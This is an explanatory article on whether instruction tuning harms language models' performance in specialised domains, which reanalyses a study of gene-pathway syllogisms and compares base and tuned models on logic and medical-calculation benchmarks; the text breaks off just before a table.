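# Does instruction tuning make chat models generalise poorly to specialised domains?

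## Instruction tuning, base models and unfamiliar domains

Instruction tuning is a stage in training large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. The developer then trains the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, which is instruction tuning in the strict sense, and usually also on people's preferences and on harmful requests. The result is a tuned model, the kind that vendors label "chat" or "instruct" and that nearly all users talk to.

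Some researchers report that instruction-tuned models stop doing the assigned task when the subject is specialised. A specialised field is one whose vocabulary, facts and conventions few outsiders know, such as genomics, clinical medicine or law. A model asked whether a conclusion follows from two premises about genes might write a paragraph about the genes instead of answering. The study that raised the question used syllogisms on biomedical subjects. Researchers who hold this view attribute the problem to either the tuning data or safety training.

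### From base model to chat model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it learns to give a high probability to whichever token in fact comes next, at every position in the text. Instruction tuning keeps the same machinery but changes what counts. Choi, Asif and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning*, write the quantity that training minimises, for an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ of $m$ tokens, as

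$$-\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The sum runs over the response tokens only, so the model is trained to predict the response given the instruction, not the instruction itself. A training example can be very short. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives the instruction "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" with the response "Le chien court."

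The change in behaviour is easy to see. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the same request to GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, and to InstructGPT, its tuned version. The request, in French, was for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. That is a sensible continuation if the text is a page of writing exercises, and useless to someone who wants a story. InstructGPT began the story. (The researchers picked the prompt to make the point, but did not pick among the outputs.)

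Preference training needs a different kind of item: one prompt, two or more responses, and a judgement about which is better. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score $r$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its training minimises

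$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chat model towards responses that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. An item might consist of the question of what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, a blunt answer, a cautious answer, and a mark against the one the rater liked less. InstructGPT in fact answered that question with a long list of uncertainties. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own guidelines were responsible, since they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Tone, length and hedging can all shift in this way without anyone intending it.

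Safety training teaches the model to refuse or limit harmful requests. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes its supervised form as tuning on refusal demonstrations and on examples filtered by category of harm. A typical example would pair a request for an email that tricks people out of their bank passwords with a brief refusal. The model may learn to refuse requests because of their wording rather than their harm. The safety data for *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) would have paired short requests starting with "Write" or "Explain" almost only with refusals, so the researchers added harmless requests with the same wording. InstructGPT had no such training and usually did what users asked, even when the request was harmful.

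In current practice these kinds of training overlap. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The models go through supervised tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning that relies heavily on answers a program can check. Safety items are mixed into the supervised and preference data instead of having their own stage. They make up about 4 per cent of the supervised data for the smaller of the two reasoning models, or roughly 90,000 items. The developers also put instruction data into the second of the three stages of base training. The average score on their base-model tests was 50.7 with that data and some worked reasoning, and 48.8 without them. Comparing such a base model with its tuned version therefore misses some of the effect of instruction data.

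### What the model receives

A base model receives only the text the user typed and continues it, whereas a tuned model receives the user's question in a different form. Given another prompt from Ouyang and colleagues, "What is the purpose of the list C in the code below?", followed by a few lines of Python, the base model GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as in an exam paper.

With a present-day tuned model, software wraps the same question in a chat template. The input consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the question and the code, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. In the tuning data, an answer always followed that last marker, so the model produces an answer. The markers are special tokens that ordinary web pages do not contain, and chat interfaces hide them.

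*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reviews work comparing the internals of base and tuned models, and notes evidence that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at the chat template's tokens. When Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data with the template's special markers in base training, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model trained with the special markers was emitting them in its output, and most of the drop came from the scoring program failing to find the answers, not from worse arithmetic. Testing a tuned model with a bare prompt, or a base model with a templated one, may therefore measure the effect of the prompt format rather than the model's ability.

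Examples in the prompt can also get a base model to answer in the right format. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples before the real question, and zero-shot prompting uses none. The examples show the model what sort of text should come next, which is part of what instruction tuning does permanently.

### What the early studies promised

Between 2021 and 2022, three projects presented evidence that tuning a model on many tasks helps it with tasks it has never seen. The best-known result is from FLAN, which Wei and colleagues at Google built from a base model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, using ten hand-written phrasings for each, and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. To test the model on one cluster, they tuned it only on the others. For example, the model tested on whether one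 sentence follows from another had not been tuned on any dataset of that type. In zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no worked examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the researchers used the phrasing that had worked best on a separate development set.

The comparison with FLAN's own base model is more informative for the present question. These are percentages of correct answers, with FLAN's averaged over phrasings:

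| Test | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Tuned, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Whether a statement follows from a passage (ANLI, round 1) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

Instruction tuning tripled the zero-shot score on trivia, and ten worked examples improved the base model's score as much. The base model already had the facts, and tuning let it produce them without examples. On ANLI, tuning added eight points, although the examples did not help the base model. A zero-shot comparison alone would make the trivia and ANLI results look like the same kind of improvement.

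FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which were written as unfinished sentences. Tuning also lowered scores on unseen tasks for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. However, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, found gains in a model of 3 billion parameters, so size alone does not determine whether tuning helps. They suggested that a different kind of pretraining and more varied prompts explained the disagreement. Their main model, T0, with 11 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four task types excluded from tuning.

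None of this shows that tuned models cope with unseen *subjects*. FLAN's clusters separate kinds of task, and a new task can still concern everyday matters. Sanh and colleagues removed datasets that needed special domain knowledge, such as biomedicine. InstructGPT comes closest to a test. Its tuning data was over 96 per cent English and contained very little code, yet it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. Ouyang and colleagues call this promising but did not measure it. They found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. But the contractors were generally told to skip items that required expertise they lacked, so the figures are least informative about specialised prompts.

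### Three ways a domain can be unfamiliar

Researchers often call a specialised domain "out of distribution", meaning that it is unlike the examples a model was trained on. The phrase can describe quite different situations, depending on which stage of training it refers to.

If a field is rare in the pretraining text, the base model has little knowledge of it to draw on, and tuning is unlikely to supply what is missing, at least according to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Laubrock summarises this hypothesis as the view that models acquire their knowledge in pretraining and that later stages mainly teach format and style. Counting the field's terms and topics in the pretraining corpus would give direct evidence of rarity, but outsiders can do this for Olmo 3 and not for most commercial models. Where a count isn't possible, one can ask the base model for the field's elementary facts,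 with worked examples in the prompt so that it doesn't fail merely because of the format. Laubrock instead chose texts that pretraining could hardly have included: unpublished messages by students, and articles from a local newspaper that apparently had never been available in digital form.

A field may instead be absent from the tuning data. A base model can be trained on thousands of genetics papers and then tuned and released without seeing one instruction about genetics. Only the tuning data can show this, and someone has to search the items themselves because category labels reveal little. In the supervised mix for Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model, mathematics makes up about 38 per cent of the items and general science about 4 per cent, with no category for medicine or law. Yet the mix also includes some 83,000 items drawn from real users' conversations, some of which may well involve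 medical or legal questions. Coverage can also differ between stages of tuning. For Olmo 3's ordinary chat model, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 227,579 supervised examples from a tool-use dataset but no preference pairs from it.

A model may also do poorly because the task format is unfamiliar, even when the subject is not. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday scene, which requires little specialised knowledge. T0's median score was 33.65 per cent when the prompt included instructions. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions and left a plain passage to finish, it rose to 57.93 per cent. A similar change in score when the format varies and the subject stays the same would be evidence of this problem.

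A syllogism about gene pathways may be unfamiliar in all of these respects at once, so we cannot tell from a low score which one caused it.

### Three questions in one claim

The claim that instruction tuning makes models generalise poorly to specialised domains also combines three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Here, a model fails when its response does not do what the instruction asked. This includes a correct remark that ignores the request, but not a wrong answer in the requested form. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark whether a response attempted the right task separately from its overall quality. We cannot tell how often this failure happens from an accuracy score that counts wrong answers and ignored instructions together.

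To test whether the unfamiliar domain makes a model ignore the instruction, researchers need to give it the same task on an ordinary subject, keeping the wording, length and difficulty as close as possible. If the model ignores the instruction just as often when the syllogisms are about dogs and furniture as when they are about genomics, the unfamiliar domain is not the cause.

Testing whether tuning causes poor performance in a specialised domain requires comparing the tuned model with the base model it came from, prompted in a way that suits the base model. Laubrock compared six base models with their tuned versions, where tuning included the preference stages as well. When the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, tuning on average made their answers less accurate, although simple classifiers reading the models' internal states could tell the two apart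 well. When they had to judge whether negated statements were true, tuning corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Because the effect of tuning depends on the judgement, it has to be measured on the task in dispute. Even then, a tuned model that does worse than its base on genomics may fall just as far behind it on cookery. Testing the whole claim therefore requires the gap difference, which is the tuned-minus-base score in the specialised domain minus the same gap in a familiar one.

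## Reading the study that raised the question

The idea that instruction tuning makes models generalise poorly to specialised domains comes from a short passage in the appendix of *SylloBio-NLI* (Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models judge syllogisms about genes. A syllogism's validity depends only on its form, so a model that has learned the form should be able to judge it in any field. Researchers had mostly tested this with everyday statements, because biomedical ones take experts a long time to write and check. Wysocka and colleagues instead generated theirs from a database.

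### Syllogisms built from a gene database

The generator starts from seven forms of argument. In the simplest, generalised modus ponens, everything in group F is also in group G, an item is in F, and so that item is in G. Each form has a plain version, one with negations, one with compound categories, and one that uses De Morgan's laws, the rules that turn "not both" into "either not the one or not the other". This gives 28 schemes.

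The team filled the schemes with names from Reactome, a public database of human biological pathways, which are series of reactions in the body's cells. Reactome groups pathways into larger pathways and lists the genes that belong to each, so a program can extract many true statements about membership. The team used only the disease branch. For most schemes, it produced 200 arguments whose conclusion follows from the premises and 200 whose conclusion does not. Reactome had too few suitable facts for three of the schemes, and the compound version of modus ponens had only 18 arguments.

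In Task 1 the model has to state whether the conclusion follows. In Task 2 it must also name the premises that establish it. The prompt for Task 1 begins by asking the model to suppose that it is a specialist who knows about signalling and metabolic molecules and the pathways they form. Next come the rules: return True if the conclusion follows from the premises, and False if it does not. The last rule is "The output should be a single word <True> or <False>." Then comes the argument, for example:

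- P1, the first premise: "Every member of Diseases of hemostasis pathway is a member of Disease pathway"
- P2, the second premise: "Gene GP1BB is a member of Diseases of hemostasis pathway"
- C, the conclusion: "Gene GP1BB is a member of Disease pathway"

The answer is True, and a reader can see that the conclusion follows without knowing any biology, including what hemostasis (the stopping of bleeding) means. Yet the prompt gives the model the role of a biologist, and the one-word limit leaves it no room to reason in writing.

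The team ran eight openly available models from 2023 and 2024. Six are the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Meta's Llama-3-8B, Google's Gemma-7b, and Mistral's Mistral-7B. The Mistral pair is not exact, since the base model is version 0.1 and the tuned model is version 0.2. The other two are Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a larger tuned model from Mistral, and BioMistral-7B, which its developers made by further training a tuned Mistral model on biomedical papers. The team formatted the instruct models' prompts with each model's own chat template, as a fair comparison requires, and took the most likely token at every step instead of sampling.

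### The appendix's inference about tuning

Wysocka and colleagues saw four kinds of response: answers in the requested form, empty responses, irrelevant text such as a copy of the prompt, and step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning was especially common with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A typical response from that model began "A nice logical puzzle! Let's break it down step by step".

The researchers infer "potential biases introduced during instruction-tuning" from this last behaviour, and they think these biases prevent a tuned model from generalising to domains that are "out-of-distribution" relative to its training set. They do not say which training set they mean. If they mean the pretraining text, the base model lacks the same material, so it is odd to blame tuning. If they mean the tuning data, someone would have to check whether it contains biomedical items, which the study does not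 do.

The study does report how often each model complied, meaning that it answered in the form the prompt demanded, whether or not the answer was right:

| Model | Type | Task 1, zero-shot | Task 1, few-shot | Task 2, zero-shot | Task 2, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Base | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Tuned | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
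| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Tuned | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7b | Base | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-7b-it | Tuned | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Tuned | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| BioMistral-7B | Tuned, then trained on papers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the zero-shot columns, every tuned model complied more often than its base version. Mistral's base model mostly copied out the prompt, and Llama's returned nothing 97 per cent of the time, which the researchers attribute to safety mechanisms. In the body of the paper, Wysocka and colleagues conclude that tuned models can do better without examples, while base models struggle to follow instructions. This is nearly the opposite of the sentence in the appendix.

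The appendix's inference therefore rests mainly on the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Mixtral's results support it slightly, since over a third of its zero-shot responses to Task 1 were not in the required form, but in Task 2 95 per cent of its responses were. Gemma-7b-it was given the same unfamiliar genes, and at least 97 per cent of its responses were in the required form in both tasks, with and without examples.

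The strongest evidence for the claim is in the few-shot columns. When the prompt included four worked examples, Llama's base model rose from 0.01 to 0.68 in Task 1, while the tuned version fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The same thing happened in Task 2. The other two pairs don't show this pattern. Gemma's two versions are nearly level, and Mistral's tuned version is still far ahead of its base model.

The layout of the few-shot prompt might partly explain this. Each example ends with "The correct answer is:" and the answer, while the prompt itself ends with the argument to judge. A base model only has to continue the pattern. A tuned model receives the whole text as one user message containing four solved puzzles and a fifth with no closing question. No one has tested this explanation, and it does not explain why the other tuned models did well.

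It is also unclear how to describe Llama's failure. Wysocka and colleagues acknowledge that the step-by-step responses may contain correct reasoning. Their list of settings doesn't give a limit on response length, so a reader can't tell whether the model would have reached a True or False if it had continued. A response that works through the puzzle at length breaks the rule about form, and a program that expects one word will reject it, but it still addresses the question, unlike an essay about the gene.

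### Right answers among the responses that complied

The study's accuracy scores count every non-compliant response as wrong. This is why they can fall far below the 50 per cent that a coin would get on a choice between True and False. In zero-shot Task 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.11 and Mistral-7B-Instruct 0.47. Dividing accuracy by the compliance rate gives the conditional accuracy, the share of right answers among the responses that complied:

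$$\text{Llama-3-8B-Instruct: } \frac{0.11}{0.14} \approx 0.79 \qquad\qquad \text{Mistral-7B-Instruct: } \frac{0.47}{0.90} \approx 0.52$$

Counting only the questions each model answered reverses the ranking. Llama was right about four times in five when it answered, while Mistral answered nearly every question and was right only slightly more than half the time. The same calculation gives about 0.83 for Mixtral, 0.64 for Gemma-7b-it and 0.53 for Gemma's base version.

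Llama's 0.79 calls for a lot of caution, however. It is the ratio of two small, rounded numbers, and rounding alone could put the true value anywhere between about 0.72 and 0.85. About half of the correct answers also came from generalised modus ponens, so the figure mostly reflects easy arguments.

They were also uneven between valid and invalid arguments. The study reports a recall of 0.18 for this model, meaning it correctly answered True to 18 per cent of the valid arguments. Valid and invalid arguments are about equally common, so an overall accuracy of 0.11 implies that it was right on only about 4 per cent of the invalid ones. An overall compliance rate of 0.14 likewise means that the rates for valid and invalid arguments add up to 0.28. The rate for valid arguments was at least 0.18, so the rate for invalid ones was at most 0.10. Llama was therefore more likely to give a one-word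 answer when the argument was valid. A model that answers True to simple valid arguments and writes a paragraph about everything else would get a high conditional accuracy without being able to spot a bad argument.

Conditional accuracy also changes how the few-shot results should be interpreted. Llama's base model complied with 68 per cent of those prompts but had an accuracy of only 0.35, so its conditional accuracy was about 0.51, no better than guessing. The examples had taught it the form of an answer. So in the setting where the tuned model fell furthest behind the base model, the base model was ahead in compliance but showed no sign of being able to do the logic.

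The study also measured faithfulness, which helps to show whether a model responds to the logic at all. The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the conclusion contained "it is true that" or "it is false that", and counted how often its answer changed as it should. A pair counted as a failure if the response to either prompt was empty or irrelevant. In zero-shot Task 1, Gemma's base version scored 0.09, because it tended to answer True to everything, while its tuned version scored 0.66. On these arguments about genes, the tuned version therefore had better compliance and conditional accuracy than the base version, and responded much more strongly to the content of the conclusion.

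### The figures in the abstract

The study's abstract gives different figures, with average zero-shot accuracy ranging from 70 per cent on generalised modus ponens down to 23 per cent on the disjunctive syllogism (everything in F is in G or H, nothing in F is in G, so everything in F is in H). It presents these as averages for zero-shot models in general, but they match the averages for only four of the eight models: the two Gemma models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mixtral. These four scored 0.59, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.84 on modus ponens, an average of 0.705, and 0.35, 0.26, 0.02 and 0.30 on the disjunctive syllogism, an average of 0.23. Over all eight models, the averages are 41 and 12 per cent.

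According to the abstract, few-shot prompting also produced gains of 14 per cent for Gemma and 43 per cent for Llama-3. Both gains are for the base models and are percentage points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Few-shot prompting lowered the F1 of the tuned versions, from 0.66 to 0.55 for Gemma and from 0.17 to zero for Llama-3.

Non-compliance can't explain all of the scores below chance. In the zero-shot version of Task 1, Gemma-7b-it complied with every prompt but scored only 0.26 on the disjunctive syllogism, about half what guessing would achieve. When a model scores this far below chance on a choice between two answers, either it is following a wrong rule or the answer key is wrong.

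There is some reason to suspect that the answer key is wrong. The paper prints a template for the compound version of this form in which every F is a G, an H or an I, no F is a G, and no F is an I. It follows that every F is an H, which is also the conclusion in the paper's logical formula. But the conclusion in the English template is that whatever belongs to F does *not* belong to H. If the test items contain the same error and the key still marks them True, a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong. The error may be only in the printed template, and Mixtral's 0.71 on disjunctive syllogisms in the few-shot test would be hard to explain if the key were wrong throughout. The researchers have released their code and data, so anyone who wants to rely on these scores can check the items.

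### Whether biomedicine was the trigger

The study has only one direct test of whether the subject matter contributed to the failures. Wysocka and colleagues replaced the real gene names with invented ones and compared accuracy. They did this for modus ponens and modus tollens, in both tasks, with and without examples, and found no statistically significant difference. Both strong and weak models performed about as well with invented names as with real ones.

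The researchers take this as evidence that the models relied more on the form of the argument and the given premises than on knowledge of biology. They also suspect that the models had seen little about human gene pathways in pretraining, in which case real and invented gene names would be about equally unfamiliar. Either way, the result counts against the idea that missing knowledge about particular genes caused the errors. It doesn't rule out an effect of the domain as a whole, because the pathway names were unchanged and the text still read like genetics. The comparison also covers only two of the seven forms.

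Comparing results within the study, where the subject never changes, provides more evidence. The table gives zero-shot scores for each form of argument, averaged over its versions. In Task 2, an answer counts as right only if the model also names the right premises.

| Form of argument | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Task 1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Task 2 | Gemma-7b-it, Task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens: all F are G, a is F, so a is G | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
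| Modus tollens: all F are G, a is not G, so a is not F | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Hypothetical syllogism 1: all F are G, all G are H, so all F are H | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Contraposition: no F is G, so no G is F | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Hypothetical syllogism 3: all F are G, some H is not G, so some H is not F | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Dilemma: every F is G or H, all G are J, all H are J, so all F are J | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
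| Disjunctive syllogism: every F is G or H, no F is G, so every F is H | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct must have complied with at least 47 per cent of the modus ponens prompts, since it got that many right. It got almost none of the dilemma prompts right, and wrong answers in the correct form made up only about 3 per cent of all its responses, so it can have complied with at most about a quarter of the dilemmas. Both sets of prompts were about genes and pathways, so the unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the difference in compliance, although it could still have lowered compliance everywhere.

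More strikingly, the same model scored 0.49 on dilemmas in Task 2, up from zero in Task 1. Its overall compliance rate rose from 0.14 to 0.64. The two prompts are almost identical, but the one for Task 2 also requests the numbers of the supporting premises and gives a sample answer, "<True, P1, P2>". A model that can correctly answer a dilemma about gene pathways, with the right premises, has not failed to generalise to gene pathways. Perhaps the sample answer made the required form clearer, or perhaps listing premises suited the model's tendency to show its work. Whatever the reason, changing the requested answer made a large difference even though the domain stayed the same.

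Adding up to five premises irrelevant to the conclusion also affected compliance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's compliance rate in Task 1, averaged over every number of added premises, including zero, was 0.07, half its rate with none added. The added premises were also about pathways, so they made the prompts longer but no more specialised.

The study has no control in everyday language, so we can't calculate the gap difference for any of the three pairs. Llama's tuned model was 13 points more compliant than its base model in the zero-shot version of Task 1 and 67 points less compliant in the few-shot version. Both differences might be the same for syllogisms about everyday subjects such as dogs.

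### The same logic on everyday subjects

In *A Syllogistic Probe*, another group (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has since tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general syllogisms, which comes closest to the missing control. They generated 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese to find out whether models follow traditional or modern logic. Traditional logic assumes that the groups in an argument have members, so "All unicorns are hairy animals" implies that some unicorns are hairy animals. Modern logic does not allow this conclusion, because there may be no unicorns. All 24 argument forms in the test are valid in traditional logic, and 15 are also valid in modern logic.

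For English arguments about things that exist, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 50.25 per cent by the traditional standard and 56.88 per cent by the modern one. If $a$ is the share of arguments that it accepted in the 15 undisputed forms, and $b$ the share in the other nine, then the two scores are

$$\frac{15a + 9b}{24} = 0.5025 \qquad\qquad \frac{15a + 9(1-b)}{24} = 0.5688$$

Adding the equations removes $b$ and gives $a \approx 0.56$, so the model accepted only 56 per cent of ordinary arguments that are valid by either standard. Its answers also varied within every form. It had accepted 75 per cent of the valid modus ponens arguments about genes. The forms and prompts differ too much for the two percentages to measure the effect of the subject, but they don't support the idea that this model reasoned well outside genomics.

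Results for other models vary widely. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Like Wysocka and colleagues, it required a one-word answer, here "correct" or "incorrect". Six models scored above 95 per cent, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly newer relative of the model at issue, scored 64.3, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 reached only 69.8. All of these models had gone through tuning, so the scores near 100 show that tuning by itself does not prevent a model from giving accurate one-word verdicts on syllogisms.

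Half of Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms used made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on the ordinary and the nonsense version of an argument 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so strange vocabulary does seem to affect a weaker tuned model's answers. The changed verdicts aren't necessarily worse, because most of the models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one, and nonsense words remove the influence of believability. The same could be true of gene names that a model has never seen. Testing the original claim would require knowing how often models broke the one-word rule, which Poddar and colleagues do not report. Few-shot prompting did lower average accuracy slightly, from 82.7 to 79.1 per cent, so Llama's trouble with examples has at least a mild parallel outside biomedicine.

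Task 11 at SemEval 2026, part of an annual set of competitions in language processing, tested the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Competitors had to judge syllogisms about things like dogs, fish and mammals, and the organisers scored both accuracy and the influence of plausibility. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) entered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model about as large as most of those in the gene study. They trained it further on syllogisms with abstract placeholders instead of real nouns, and it scored 96.34 per cent. An instruction-tuned model of this size can evidently learn to do the task reliably.

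Several other entries divided the work between a language model and a program. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, found that Qwen3 4B, a still smaller model, scored 84 per cent on their validation set when it judged arguments directly. When it only translated the sentences into logical formulas and a theorem prover gave the verdict, the score was 96 per cent. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help identify the form of each argument, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. Their system earned a perfect score in the basic English contest. That is impressive for the combined system, but it is little evidence of whether the language model could have judged the arguments itself.

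In the competition, Kartáč and colleagues checked the 21 validation arguments that their system had apparently got wrong and found that ten had incorrect labels. They traced only two to clear mistakes by the system. The organisers seem to have corrected such labels in the final test. Such errors are easy to make when a program writes thousands of arguments, which is another reason to inspect the disjunctive syllogisms in SylloBio-NLI.

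No one seems to have published a rerun of the gene syllogisms on newer models, and the later results don't test the original claim. They show that many tuned models can handle the logic and the one-word format on everyday subjects, but not how the same models would do on Reactome's pathways or how their base versions would compare. Because the generator keeps its sentence templates separate from the names that fill them, researchers could run the base and tuned versions of a current model on the original items and on copies with household nouns, and score compliance separately from accuracy.

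## Comparing tuned models with their base versions

Running the base and tuned versions of a model on both gene and household syllogisms would give four scores. If $T$ stands for the tuned model's score and $B$ for the base model's, the gap difference is

$$G = (T_{\text{specialised}} - B_{\text{specialised}}) - (T_{\text{familiar}} - B_{\text{familiar}})$$

A negative $G$ means that tuning helped less, or did more harm, in the specialised domain, as the claim predicts. If $G$ is close to zero, tuning changed both scores by about the same amount. If it is positive, tuning helped more, or did less harm, in the specialised domain.

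The two gaps still matter separately. If tuning raises the familiar score by 20 points and the specialised score by 5, $G$ is −15, but the tuned model is still the better choice for specialised work. If tuning instead lowers the familiar score by 30 points and the specialised score by 5, $G$ is +25, even though tuning did harm in both domains. Calculating $G$ twice, once with compliance rates and once with conditional accuracy, is also useful because a model may ignore instructions more often in a specialised domain without reasoning any worse when it does answer.

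### Keeping the comparison fair

An error cancels out in the subtraction if it changes both gaps by the same amount. Suppose a scoring program rejects some of the tuned model's right answers. If this lowers the model's score by ten points in each domain, $G$ stays the same. If it does so in only one domain, $G$ is off by ten points. Researchers therefore need to use the same task format, prompts, sampling and scoring in both domains.

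They also need questions of similar difficulty. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to further train a small model, which already followed instructions, on school mathematics. The training raised the model's score by about 3 points on the easiest two levels of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but made no measurable difference on the hardest two. Comparing the hard problems with the easy ones would give a gap difference of between −3 and −4 points, although every problem was about mathematics.

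The comparison needs a prompt that the base model can follow. On *LiveFact* (2026), a test of detecting fake news, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 5.14 per cent and the tuned version 49.96, mainly because the base model did not answer in the required format. The base version of Qwen3-8B did not have this problem and scored 61.10, close to the tuned model's 63.62. A strict zero-shot test can therefore make tuning look very helpful for one model and almost useless for another.

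In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models for lists of facts about films, sport, politics and similar subjects, and scored the lists for correct and missing items. They gave worked examples only to the base models, so the prompts were unequal, but each suited the model that received it. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 4.9 per cent before tuning and 8.3 per cent after it, and a larger Qwen model rose from 8.6 to 13.4 per cent. The same arrangement would work for comparing the gap between general and specialised scores in base and tuned models, if the researchers used it in both domains.

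Finally, $G$ combines the sampling error of four scores. With 500 questions in each domain and independent scores near 50 per cent, its 95 per cent margin of error is about ±9 points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows this margin, but a gap difference of 3 or 4 points on a test of that size would still be weak evidence of a real difference.

### Eight pairs of models on medical calculations

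*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this comparison. It tests eight base models and their tuned versions from five families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM, DeepSeek and Kimi. The models range from 600 million to a trillion parameters.

The specialised test was MedCalc, a set of over 1,000 clinical calculations of 55 types, including drug dosages and risk scores. The tests of ordinary mathematics included the GSM8K school problems. Each model made 20 attempts at every question and got credit if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@20.

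On MedCalc without worked examples, the base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers conclude that the gains from instruction tuning do not reliably transfer to a specialised domain. But most of the base models also won on GSM8K, often by much more. The table gives the tuned score minus the base score, in percentage points, and the gap difference that follows from it:

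| Model | GSM8K gap, zero-shot | MedCalc gap, zero-shot | Gap difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.66 | −12.32 | −10.66 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.48 | −22.63 | −8.15 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.15 | −33.14 | −38.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.72 | +4.78 | +34.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.70 | −9.94 | +20.76 |
| Llama3-70B | −32.67 | −6.78 | +25.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.69 | +2.82 | +29.51 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.23 | −6.11 | +25.12 |

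The tuned version of Llama3-70B trailed its base model by 6.8 points on medical calculations and by 32.7 on school mathematics. Kimi-K2 shows the same pattern. All five of the larger tuned models did worse relative to their base versions on school mathematics than on medical calculations, while the three smallest did the reverse. If these scores are sound, they count against the idea that the medical domain makes the larger tuned models fall behind.

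The GSM8K scores are hard to believe, though. The tuned version of Kimi-K2 scored 67.6 per cent, while tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters, scored 84.8 per cent. Kimi-K2 did better on medical calculations, with 70.1 per cent, than on GSM8K's school arithmetic. It also scored 94.2 on MATH-500, whose problems are much harder. When the prompt included eight worked examples, its GSM8K score rose to 95.8. Eight examples cannot teach a model that much arithmetic, so the low score probably reflects a problem with the prompt or the answer format.

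Worked examples change the result of the whole comparison. The researchers used eight for GSM8K and one for MedCalc:

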